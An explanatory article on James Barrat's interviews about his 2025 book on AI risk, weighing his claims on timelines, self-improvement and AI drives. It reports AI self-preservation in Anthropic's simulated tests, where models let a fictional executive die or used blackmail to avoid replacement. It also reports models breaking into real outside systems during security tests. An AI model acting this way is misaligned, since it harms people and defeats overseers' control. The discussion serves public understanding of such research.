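# James Barrat's interviews and talks on The Intelligence Explosion

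## Who is James Barrat, and where did he speak about the book?

James Barrat (born 1960) is an American documentary filmmaker and author who has warned since 2013 that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and wipe out humanity. St. Martin's Press published his second book on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything*, in September 2025. Over the next eight months he presented its argument on podcasts, at two book festivals and on a public-radio call-in show, where some of the audience objected.

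Barrat came to AI from television. He earned a philosophy degree from Davidson College in 1983, wrote stage plays in his twenties and got his first broadcasting job as a scriptwriter for National Geographic Television. Most of his films are not about computers. Macmillan Speakers' *James Barrat*, his profile at his publisher's lecture bureau, lists *The Gospel of Judas* (2006) and *The Rise of the Black Pharaohs* (2014) for National Geographic. He also made *Spillover: Zika, Ebola and Beyond* (2016) and *Facing Suicide* (2022), a 90-minute documentary with a companion book, for the public broadcaster PBS.

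The exception came in 2000, when he worked on a film about Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Singularity Weblog's *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, he interviewed the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for the film. Clarke, who wrote the story of *2001* with Kubrick, told him that the most intelligent creature on the planet steers the future, a remark Barrat has repeated ever since.

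In WXXI's radio interview *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (12 May 2026), Barrat said he started a book around 2009 that he meant as a celebration. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had impressed him, and he thought of the internet as a giant brain with an intelligence of its own. Then he noticed that the experts he heard lecture would talk for 45 or 50 minutes and mention in the last five that AI might create problems nobody could control, or might destroy us. He called this the "five minute problem" and made it his subject.

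Barrat's *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* appeared in October 2013. It described how a machine with human-level abilities could improve itself until it far surpassed people, and why such a machine would be dangerous even if nobody built it to do harm. At a book event that year, Barrat said intelligent machines would "develop their own drives like resource acquisition and self-protection." C-SPAN recorded the remark, and WXXI replayed the clip.

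"I didn't originate most of these ideas," Barrat said in May 2026, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro in particular. Yudkowsky has worked on the danger of extinction from AI since 2000. Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in a 2008 paper on what he called basic AI drives that goal-seeking AI will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its goal. Barrat has contributed as a reporter, interviewing the researchers and presenting their arguments to people who will never read the papers.

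The first book also led to a second career as a lecturer. His speakers' bureau, Macmillan Speakers, publishes thanks from Purdue, Richmond and Davidson, and from an ethics institute that drew about 350 people to hear him. The bureau's description of his standard talk still lists Google, IBM, the military research agency DARPA and the National Security Agency as builders of smart machines, but not OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. That omission gives some idea of how much the field changed between his two books.

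### The 2025 book

*The Intelligence Explosion* was released on 2 September 2025. Macmillan Speakers gives that date, Goodreads gives it for the Kindle edition, and a podcast from the same day called the book "just-released." Some online sources give 10 June, which was an earlier planned date, or 16 September, which conflicts with the other evidence.

Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a prologue, thirteen chapters and an epilogue. The first two chapters are about the worst that could happen (the second is titled "The worst gets worser"). The next three are about today's AI. Two of them look "under the hood," one with a subtitle that includes "unreliable, unpredictable, and illegal," and the third puts the technology on trial. The three after that give the book its name and treat the intelligence explosion as a detonation with a fuse, "two roads to ignition" and a countdown.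 The two roads are probably a fast one and a slow one. In an excerpt published by Big Think, a website about ideas, Barrat (2025) describes a "slow route" in which people lose their jobs and, with them, their political weight.

The ninth chapter covers alignment, the problem of making AI's goals match people's. The titles of the last four chapters are less descriptive; one is "How will you spend your money when you're dead?" The references fill 37 pages. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly calls the book a "bleak survey," and the publisher's own summary describes "modest benefits and catastrophic consequences."

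### The terms he uses

Barrat relies on half a dozen terms in his interviews. He explains most of them in *The Intelligence Explosion*, a short piece he wrote for the Next Big Idea Club, a nonfiction book club, around the time of the book's release.

*Generative AI*, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from large amounts of data. Chatbots run on a kind of generative AI called a *large language model*, which engineers train to predict the next piece of text. In May 2026 Barrat told WXXI listeners, in lay terms, that the model turns words into numbers, takes the numbers apart in a kind of virtual space, and turns the result back into words, always "searching for the next best word."

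*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Barrat's 2025 definition was broader, "nearly any task a human can, in any field," which would include physical work such as plumbing. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Barrat defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems "in a variety of novel environments," a definition he credited in May 2026 to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. This definition doesn't require a machine to be conscious or alive, and Barrat relies on this when listeners object that computers are neither.

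The *intelligence explosion* is the step from AGI to superintelligence. The idea belongs to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good published it in 1965, and his argument is short:

1. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
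3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can, and the better machine can design one better still.
4. Machine intelligence runs away from ours. The first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it stays docile enough for them to control.

Barrat took the title of his first book, *Our Final Invention*, from the fourth step. The title of his second, *The Intelligence Explosion*, had already appeared in 2013 as the heading of an excerpt from the first book, which the website io9 published as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

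In his 2025 retelling of Good's argument, Barrat starts with a machine "as smart as a human" and says that it might soon be able to make itself smarter, whereas Good started with a machine far more intelligent than any human. Barrat's premise is weaker and so easier to accept, but less follows from it. A machine equal to one person would add about as much as one more engineer to a project that already employs thousands, though its owners could run a great many copies.

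Either version also needs an assumption about how hard the next improvement is. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. If each new design is no harder than the last, the successor needs six months and the one after it three, so any number of generations fits inside two years, which is an explosion. If each design is twice as hard as the last, every generation takes a full year, so speed still doubles annually but people have time to react. If each is four times as hard, the generations take one year, then two, then four, and progress slows. Good's four steps do not establish which case is real.

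*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want and value. Barrat's 2025 text similarly says that trouble comes if a machine's goals "aren't perfectly lined up with what's good for humans." When the WXXI host Evan Dawson asked him in May 2026 what the word meant, he said instead that we should not create something we then have to compete with for resources. That is only one way for alignment to fail, since a machine could leave our resources alone and still do things nobody wanted. His answer makes more sense in light of Omohundro's drives. If every goal-seeking machine gathers resources, then a powerful one with almost any goal becomes a competitor.

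### Where he spoke, and what remains of it

Barrat joined the interviewer Adam Ford for Future Day 2025, before the book came out. On release day, he appeared for fifteen minutes on the podcast The Next Big Idea Daily, in the episode *What Happens When AI Outsmarts Us?* (2025). The episode was apparently a reading, though its listing could pass for that of an interview. The book club's magazine ran the same piece as *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, with a note that Barrat reads the audio version himself. The two printed versions differ only in minor details, such as whether an intelligence explosion "could" or "would" come with incredible upsides. The warning accompanying the episode, that we "could be sleepwalking" into being outpaced, is the host's paraphrase of the book.

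In November he went to two festivals. On Sunday the 9th, he had a 45-minute session on AI and "the fate of humanity" in the C-SPAN2 tent at the Texas Book Festival in Austin. The festival also listed Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had advised the White House on competition policy, for the session. It probably aired live, because it began at 11:15 in Austin, or 12:15 Eastern, and Shelf Awareness' *This Weekend on Book TV* (2025) lists C-SPAN2's festival coverage as resuming at 12:15 that day.

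Two weeks later, on Sunday 23 November, he shared a session with the author Adam Becker, according to Miami Book Fair's *The Instability & Inherent Danger of AI*. The fair's calendar confirms the year. Becker's book attacks the futures that technology billionaires promise, so the pairing offered more than agreement between the two authors.

Steve Tarter, a former newspaper reporter in Peoria, Illinois, interviewed Barrat for his podcast, Read Beat. The episode page, *"The Intelligence Explosion" by James Barrat*, is undated, but the best guess is late 2025 or early 2026. Tarter's written summary is an unreliable record of what the two men said, because its five headings match those of the Next Big Idea piece word for word and its one long quotation, about unpredictable machines, seems to come from the 2013 book. The summary also includes a new comparison of Gaza with Dresden and Hiroshima,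 but Tarter paraphrases it.

The two long conversations date from 2026. In *109. Intelligence explosion with James Barrat* (Byford and Barrat, 2026), Barrat talked for an hour with Ben Byford, an AI ethics consultant who hosts The Machine Ethics Podcast. According to the episode page, they were "trying to stay positive", and no transcript is available. On 12 May, Barrat spoke on WXXI, the public broadcaster in Rochester, New York. The host, Dawson, was friendly. He had interviewed Barrat in 2014, soon after his show began, and he introduced *Our Final Invention* as one of the most important books of the century. Most of the hard questions came from listeners, by phone, email and YouTube comment.

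| Date | Where | Format | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | The Next Big Idea Daily | Podcast, 15 minutes, apparently a reading | Recording; Barrat's own text |
| Undated | Big Think | Excerpt from the book | Barrat's own text |
| 9 November 2025 | Texas Book Festival, Austin | Session, 45 minutes, with Tim Wu | Programme entry |
| 23 November 2025 | Miami Book Fair | Session with Adam Becker | Programme entry |
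| Undated, probably late 2025 or early 2026 | Read Beat, with Steve Tarter | Podcast interview | Recording; host's summary |
| 3 March 2026 | The Machine Ethics Podcast, with Ben Byford | Podcast interview, one hour | Recording; episode notes |
| 12 May 2026 | *Connections* on WXXI, with Evan Dawson | Radio interview with audience questions, 53 minutes | Recording; full captions |

Apart from the book itself, the verbatim record for 2025 consists of the Next Big Idea piece and the Big Think excerpt, both of which Barrat wrote in advance, without an interviewer. The only full transcript of him answering questions about the book is from WXXI, more than eight months after publication. Names in that transcript need checking, because the captions spell his own as "Barrett" and apparently Yudkowsky's as "Bukowski."

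The May 2026 interview also can't substitute for the missing 2025 ones, because Barrat's tone had changed. The release-day text has a full paragraph on what superintelligence could do for people, from curing diseases to reversing ageing, and ends with "incredible benefits" weighed against "existential dangers." In May 2026 he told Dawson, "I used to try to be measured about this, but I stopped trying."

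## What did he say about ChatGPT and how soon machines will surpass us?

In a short piece for the Next Big Idea Club in September 2025, Barrat complained that the designers of generative AI can't explain its answers, that it makes things up, and that it picks up skills nobody gave it. These faults concern him mostly because he expects the unpredictability to get worse as companies approach AGI.

### Can anyone explain what a chatbot does?

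Barrat calls generative AI a "black box." People can see the training data and the output, he wrote, but "even the designers cannot explain what happens on the inside." He made the same complaint in 2013 about neural networks, the technology that language models now use. He wrote that nobody could ever verify that they are safe, because nobody understands what happens between input and output.

This is partly right. A language model is a very long list of numbers, and its developers can read every one of them and follow the arithmetic that turns a prompt into the next word. But they usually can't say why the arithmetic produced one answer rather than another. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work backwards from the numbers to the reasons. They have found patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts and can trace some of the steps behind some answers, but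 nobody can do this for everything a large model does. Barrat put it more fairly on WXXI in May 2026, when he mentioned these researchers and said that "the resolution is not very good."

People can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. According to Publishers Weekly, Barrat's book grants that language models are transparent and can help researchers, and he may have had this written reasoning in mind. If so, his point about transparency has become weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

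### The chocolate study

To illustrate invented facts, or "hallucinations," Barrat made up an answer that a chatbot might give. It says that a 2019 study by Dr. Leah Wolfe of Stanford found that 73 percent of people who eat chocolate daily have better memories, and it cites volume 12 of the *Journal of Cognitive Enhancement*, with an issue number. Neither the researcher nor the study exists. The journal is real, but it started in 2017 and so had no volume 12 in 2019. A reader who checked would catch the error quickly, but the precise details make checking seem unnecessary.

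Models do this because developers train them to continue text plausibly, and a plausible reference looks the same whether or not the study exists. Further training can teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but companies have done this to very different degrees. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guessed, rather than declined to answer, among the questions it didn't get right. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

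These rates are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right. At a rate of 59%, it would give about 24 false answers and decline the other 16 questions. At 4%, it would give one or two false answers. So Barrat's warning still applies to some of the best models available, but developers can greatly reduce the fault he described.

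### Surprise skills and common sense

Barrat's third complaint is that bigger models start "picking up surprise skills," such as translating and writing code, "even though nobody programmed them to do that." But nobody programmed a language model's grammar either. Engineers program the training, and the model gets its skills from the text, which contains plenty of translations and code. Translation is an especially odd example. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation.

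The better version of the complaint is that developers can't always predict what a larger model will be able to do. Some of the surprise comes from how they measure performance. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes it 60% of the time. When developers score only completed tasks, steady progress on the steps looks like a sudden new skill. This explanation doesn't much help a company decide whether a model is safe to release, because what the model can do in the world depends on finishing the task.

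After describing an AI that is told to eliminate cancer and does so by eliminating people, Barrat also wrote that "common sense is not something AI has ever demonstrated." In the everyday meaning of common sense, he was wrong when he wrote it, because chatbots in 2025 answered questions about how to eliminate cancer by discussing screening, vaccines and drugs.

He has a better case if he means sound judgement across a whole job. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, said in November 2026 that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. Testing for this kind of judgement is hard. In August 2026 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed on Quanta Magazine's podcast how to adapt to AI the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. One of her cautionary examples was a horse in the early 1900s that seemed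 to do arithmetic but was actually reading its questioners' body language.

### How soon?

Barrat did not give a year for AGI's arrival in any of his published 2025 texts. In the Next Big Idea Club piece, he says only "if we ever reach AGI." If he gave a year at the festivals or on Read Beat, no transcript records it.

Barrat came closest to saying how soon in the book excerpt on Big Think. A television presenter asked Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, whether AI would replace human workers on a massive scale, and Suleyman talked about the long term, "over many decades." Barrat (2025) joked that Suleyman added those words to avoid "a hail of smartphones," and replied, "I don't think we have many decades to preserve a role for ourselves." He added that most experts expect it much sooner than Suleyman does.

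The excerpt also describes a route to AGI through multimodal AI, which takes in images, video, speech and sensor data as well as text. Barrat quotes Mitchell's remark that human intelligence involves physical reasoning and "physical interaction with the world," and concludes that richer data would be a big step towards general intelligence. Her remark could just as well support a longer timeline, since watching video is not the same as handling objects.

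### A million times more intelligent

On WXXI in May 2026, Barrat said that AGI "hasn't been created yet" but that we were getting close. He said that once a machine is as smart as a person, its intelligence "will double regularly," probably within days or months, and it will soon be a million times more intelligent than we are. His 2025 book also used the million-fold figure, as Publishers Weekly's review shows.

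Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024 and twenty by 1,048,576, so how long it takes to grow a millionfold depends only on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | To 1,000 times human | To a million times human |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 days | 20 days |
| One month | 10 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Seven months | 5 years 10 months | 11 years 8 months |
| Two years | 20 years | 40 years |

Barrat gave no evidence for the figures of days or months. The seven-month row is based on *The peril and opportunity of artificial superintelligence (Rebroadcast)*, an episode of the public-radio programme 1A, which mentions an analysis in which AI's abilities double every seven months. That figure probably comes from the evaluator METR, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take humans. A machine that can do a two-hour task is not obviously twice as intelligent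 as one that can do a one-hour task.

The first difficulty with the argument is that doubling needs a scale with a zero and equal units, and intelligence has no such scale. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Barrat defines intelligence as solving problems in a variety of novel environments, but a machine that already solves 60% of those problems can't double its score. Speed is easier to make sense of. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, but it would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

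The second difficulty is the assumption of a constant pace. In the opening chapter of *Our Final Invention*, Barrat imagined an AI called the Busy Child that rewrites its own program every few minutes, gaining 3% each time, and is a thousand times more intelligent than any human within two days. The arithmetic works, since 234 gains of 3% multiply to about a thousand, and two days allow twelve minutes for each. But if every gain were 1% smaller than the one before (3%, then 2.97%, then 2.94%), the machine would never get past about 20 times its starting level, however long it ran. A machine 20 times as intelligent as a human would still be enough to worry about, but it would be far short of a million times.

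Barrat responded to talk of a ceiling on intelligence by saying that dogs, chimpanzees and humans stand on a ladder, and that we have no reason to think it ends with us. This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling or that the rungs are evenly spaced. In the same interview he illustrated exponential growth with water lilies that double every few days, but their growth also has a limit, since they stop spreading once they cover the pond.

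### Could it feed itself?

People who expect a runaway have better arguments than the lily example. Patel argues that AI research is unusually easy to score. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and ideas that improve that score tend to help elsewhere. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same methods now work in many fields. Patel expects AI systems doing AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years.

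Barrat's figure of a million also has a rough counterpart in the research literature. The essay *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* cites an estimate by Forethought, a research group, that total research capability would grow about fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes between eight and nine years. But the estimate is for combined research effort, and a million times more research isn't the same as a mind a million times as clever. Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore discuss a century of progress in a decade, which doesn't require a unit of intelligence.

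The sceptics' best arguments are about bottlenecks. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game, which takes costly data. Patel replies that improving the data is itself machine-learning work, mainly better filtering and better synthetic text, so AI could do it too.

Experiments may be a tighter constraint. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss breakthroughs, including the transformer, that only help at large scale. Many automated researchers with small experiment budgets could try such an idea on a small model, see no benefit and discard it. Tillman also doubts one estimate of how far AI could exceed the brain's efficiency, because it implies an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years.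 Davidson thinks data shortages, at least, wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, arguing that nobody knows how to make current AI build cutting-edge successors on its own. Part of his evidence was that coding models struggled with anything beyond simple demos, which is no longer true. Idle Words' sceptical talk *Superintelligence* (2016) makes a point that has held up better. Before the first atomic test, physicists asked whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and they could work out the answer because they understood nuclear reactions. Nobody has the equations to do the same for intelligence, so neither Barrat nor his critics can establish whether it will double every month.

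### What forecasters said in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) comes closest to Barrat's view. Every forecaster in it thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Rodriguez interviewed the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, a week after Barrat's book came out, and warned in her introduction to the episode that people might have only "a few more years" to solve alignment.

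*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's advances, and "every occupation" is a demanding standard. Even so, both dates are more than two decades away, which counts against Barrat's claim that most experts expect something substantially shorter than Suleyman's "many decades."

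Google DeepMind found that AI was not significantly speeding up its own development, even though it wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader of the lab, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

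Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI to keep up its old pace. Neither statement directly tests the doubling Barrat describes, because he says it starts when AI reaches parity with humans.

### What he got wrong in 2013

Looking back on WXXI, Barrat thought he had got it "mostly right," with one large exception. He hadn't expected private companies to be first to AGI. He had thought it would be the National Security Agency (NSA) or another part of the government, because the NSA had a secret budget of $50 billion and most of today's AI companies didn't exist. (The $52.6 billion "black budget" that leaked in 2013 covered all the US intelligence agencies, and the NSA's share was about $11 billion.)

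Barrat is a little hard on himself. In November 2013 he told Science Book a Day (2013) that human-level AI was "job number one" for Google and IBM as well as for the NSA and DARPA, and his book listed Google and several small firms alongside DARPA. But 33rd Square's *James Barrat on Our Final Invention* (2013) reports that he suspected the NSA and the CIA were using DARPA to develop AI for military purposes, which fits his memory better.

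His dates from that period vary widely. He told Smithsonian Magazine that machines would equal and then surpass us "in this century," and Purdue University's *Dawn or Doom* advertised his 2014 keynote with the phrase "within the next few decades." Coast to Coast AM's *Promise & Perils of AI* (2013) summarises him as expecting self-aware, self-improving computers in the 2020s. His publisher's blurb said "in as little as a decade," and WXXI's description of the 2026 broadcast credits him with a similar warning in 2014. A decade had passed since both warnings by the time he told Dawson that AGI didn't exist. But 33rd Square also reports that he mostly shared the timeline of Kurzweil, who predicts human-level AI by 2029.

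## How did he say AI could destroy humanity, and who disagreed?

Barrat's case for extinction doesn't need a machine that hates people. In his September 2025 piece for the Next Big Idea Club and on WXXI in May 2026, he argued roughly as follows:

1. The most intelligent species on the planet steers the future. At the moment that is us.
2. An AI with almost any goal will gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help it reach the goal.
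3. People use the same resources and can reach the off switch, so they are in its way.
4. When a far more intelligent competitor turns up, we lose.

The conclusion "seems axiomatic," he said in May 2026, and he didn't know why more people don't get it.

Barrat's argument starts from Arthur C. Clarke's remark to him, which fairly describes what happened to chimpanzees. But chimpanzees didn't design humans, whereas the people who build an AI have some influence over what it pursues. Clarke's remark is about who would win a conflict between humans and AI, and Barrat relies on Steve Omohundro to show that there would be one.

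### Did Omohundro prove it?

Barrat told WXXI listeners in May 2026 that Omohundro "proved mathematically" in 2008 that AI will covet resources and resist shutdown. In a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro said only that he would "argue" for these drives, according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

His example was a robot that plays chess. It can't play if somebody turns it off, so by its own standard shutdown is about the worst thing that can happen, and it will try to prevent it. More computers and energy would help it play, and its goal doesn't rule out taking them from people. Omohundro said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess."

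The theorem used in the talk is about consistency. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, you will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off. The expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann in the 1940s, implies that an agent that avoids all such traps behaves as if it were maximising a single score. The theorem doesn't limit what the score measures, so an AI that scored highest by shutting down on request would satisfy it.

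Omohundro used informal reasoning to get from the theorem to the drives for self-protection and resource-gathering. He also allowed for exceptions, describing the drives in the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted."

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) later put the argument in mathematical form. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, they called the existing arguments "purely philosophical" and built a simple model. Its universe consists of separate regions, and the agent cares what happens in only some of them. Resources from one region can only widen the agent's options elsewhere. So if the agent can strip a region it doesn't care about without lasting loss, it never does worse by doing so and often does better. It trades with the inhabitants only while trade gains it more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares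 said their results support Omohundro "insofar as these simple models apply to reality."

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues looked at how many possible goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified example, a robot can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes are given random values, shutting down is best a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of the possible goals favour staying on. With 99 outcomes instead of three, 99% do. But developers don't pick goals at random, and the theorems are about perfect planners. Turner and colleagues left extending them to systems that learn for future work.

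Philosophers still disagree about how much this establishes. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examined the leading defences, including the theorems, and argued that none is strong enough to support the case for existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic. It concludes that the formal results are more likely to predict the behaviour of agents with a chance at near-absolute power, which is the kind of machine Barrat has in mind. Barrat could fairly have said that Omohundro made a serious argument and that others have proved versions of it in simplified settings.

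Even an AI with these drives might not come into conflict with us. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention the physicist Frank Tipler, who thinks resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone, and Waser, who expects AI to become ethical because cooperation is useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model gives some reason to doubt both views. Abundant resources elsewhere in the universe don't protect people who live on top of the nearest supply, and cooperation lasts only while the weaker party has something to offer.

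### The dangers he named in 2025

Barrat's September 2025 text illustrates the argument with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. A superintelligent AI that is told to make paperclips, but isn't given very careful instructions, turns all the matter in the universe into paperclips, "including you and me." The example fits Omohundro's reasoning, because people are just another source of material to such an AI.

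The example of an AI that eliminates cancer by eliminating people is weaker, since it seems to need a machine that is very capable at everything except understanding the request. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite a better one, in which an AI kidnaps people as test subjects for its cancer research. That AI understands the request perfectly but gives no weight to anything else.

He also warned that AI-controlled weapons could escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, and compared this to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, which he blamed on high-frequency trading algorithms. US regulators traced the crash to one large automated sell order, whose effect high-speed traders then amplified. The fall in stock futures stopped after the exchange's own system paused trading for five seconds. Two armies would have no equivalent system to pause them, which supports Barrat's warning.

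His remaining examples were about what people do with AI. He wrote that surveillance systems were turning into "enhanced weapons systems in Gaza right now," and mentioned the monitoring of tens of millions of people in Xinjiang and of the US border with Mexico. The publisher's blurb for the audiobook, as Playaway prints it, goes further and says that the Israeli military uses AI-enhanced surveillance "to facilitate genocide in Gaza." In May 2026 Barrat called AI targeting in Gaza and Iran "tragic" because it had no checks and balances.

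These charges are serious, but they support the extinction argument only indirectly. Although people chose the war and the goals in Gaza, armies are getting used to acting on a machine's recommendations with little time to question them.

### How would it actually kill everyone?

A listener named Jeff had emailed Dawson to complain that his guests never explain specifically how AI would destroy civilisation. Dawson raised the complaint with Barrat in May 2026, and Barrat gave the electrical grid and nanobots as examples. Later in the hour he added psychological manipulation.

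In the grid scenario, an AI gets onto the internet and cuts the power across the United States. Refrigeration fails, babies who rely on formula starve, and canned food runs out. Barrat said Congress had estimated that only one person in ten would be alive a year later.

That figure probably comes from the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), the record of a July 2008 hearing. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described a then unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which a nuclear weapon explodes about 300 miles above Nebraska and its electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics across the country. After a year, 90% of the population is dead. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a commission on the threat, replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He reasoned that a basically rural economy could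 support about 30 million people, and said that nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million.

The estimate came from a novelist. An expert witness found it plausible, but Congress never adopted it. The estimate also assumes physical destruction. Bartlett said that large transformers would take about a year and a half to replace. Graham contrasted this with the blackout of August 2003, when the protective equipment worked, nothing in the power system was damaged, and power returned within two days. For the estimate to apply, an AI would have to destroy equipment rather than just cause a blackout like that one. Graham did name a widespread cyberattack as another potentially catastrophic threat.

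Even on those figures, tens of millions of Americans would survive. Barrat said he thought the rest of the world was less equipped to cope, but Graham told the committee that America was unusually vulnerable because it depends heavily on electronics.

Barrat said that nanobots built by an AI would take matter apart at the atomic level and rebuild it as "computronium," material for computing. Such nanobots could destroy humanity, but nobody has built anything like them, and his only evidence that an AI could build them was that it would be a thousand times more intelligent than we are. He conceded that some of this sounds like science fiction.

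Barrat had more evidence for manipulation. He cited Frances Haugen, the whistleblower who gave Congress Meta's internal research on Instagram's harm to its users, and said that chatbots were already drawing people into suicide and homicide. If weak systems can do this unintentionally, a superintelligence could presumably do much more on purpose. But he didn't explain how influencing individuals would lead to killing everyone. A superintelligence would more likely use manipulation to persuade people to give it access, money or weapons.

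Dawson defended the gaps by saying that people can't expect to predict a mind that exceeds theirs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point with chess, where you can't predict a much stronger program's next move but can predict that it will win. This is a good answer to someone who demands a detailed plan, but only if they already accept that the machine is working against us.

### The AI that let a man suffocate

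Barrat's most alarming evidence in May 2026 was an experiment in which, he said, an AI arranged for "its maker" to be put in an environment without oxygen because the man was planning to unplug it. "They are nightmare stories and they are real," he said.

He was apparently describing Anthropic's 2025 "Agentic Misalignment" tests, which put no real person in danger. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, researchers had a model monitor emergency alerts at a simulated company and let it cancel them. Kyle, a fictional executive, became trapped in a server room with falling oxygen, which triggered an automatic call for help. The AI hadn't put him there. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* says that the executive had planned to replace the model and that several of the models tested cancelled the alert.

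In a related test, models could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, for instance by threatening to reveal an affair. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* reported that Claude and Google's Gemini resorted to blackmail 96% of the time and Meta's Llama 4 only 12%. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, also gave 96% as the highest rate.

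The real experiment is still worrying. Several models let a simulated man die when his survival conflicted with their goals, and Lawfare notes that today's models aren't even very goal-oriented. But the researchers built an extreme scenario to find out whether this could happen at all, so the rates don't measure how often it would happen in an office. The gap between Llama and Claude suggests that the behaviour depends on how developers train a model, which fits Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted" better than Barrat's version.

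FOX 29 said it was unclear whether models would behave this way outside a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) has since provided some evidence of a related problem. It describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic judged that they discounted signs to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. This is close to the behavior of Omohundro's obsessive chess robot, though the models were trying to complete a task, not resist shutdown.

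### What the listeners said

Linda, a WXXI listener, sided with Barrat in May 2026 and compared AI's promoters to drug dealers handing out candy. But several people found weaknesses in his argument.

Dallas asked why an AI that resists being turned off would shut down the power grid. Barrat said it would wait until it had another source of power, or would black out only part of the country. On how it would power itself, he said "it just will," which nobody can check. He said it could "cut off the eastern seaboard from power if it lived in California." A regional blackout would work as a way to take hostages, since the mainland United States does have separate grids (three main ones, not the five he mentioned), but it wouldn't kill everyone. An AI also needs people to repair power lines and make replacement chips, so it would need robots that could do all this before it could survive without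 people.

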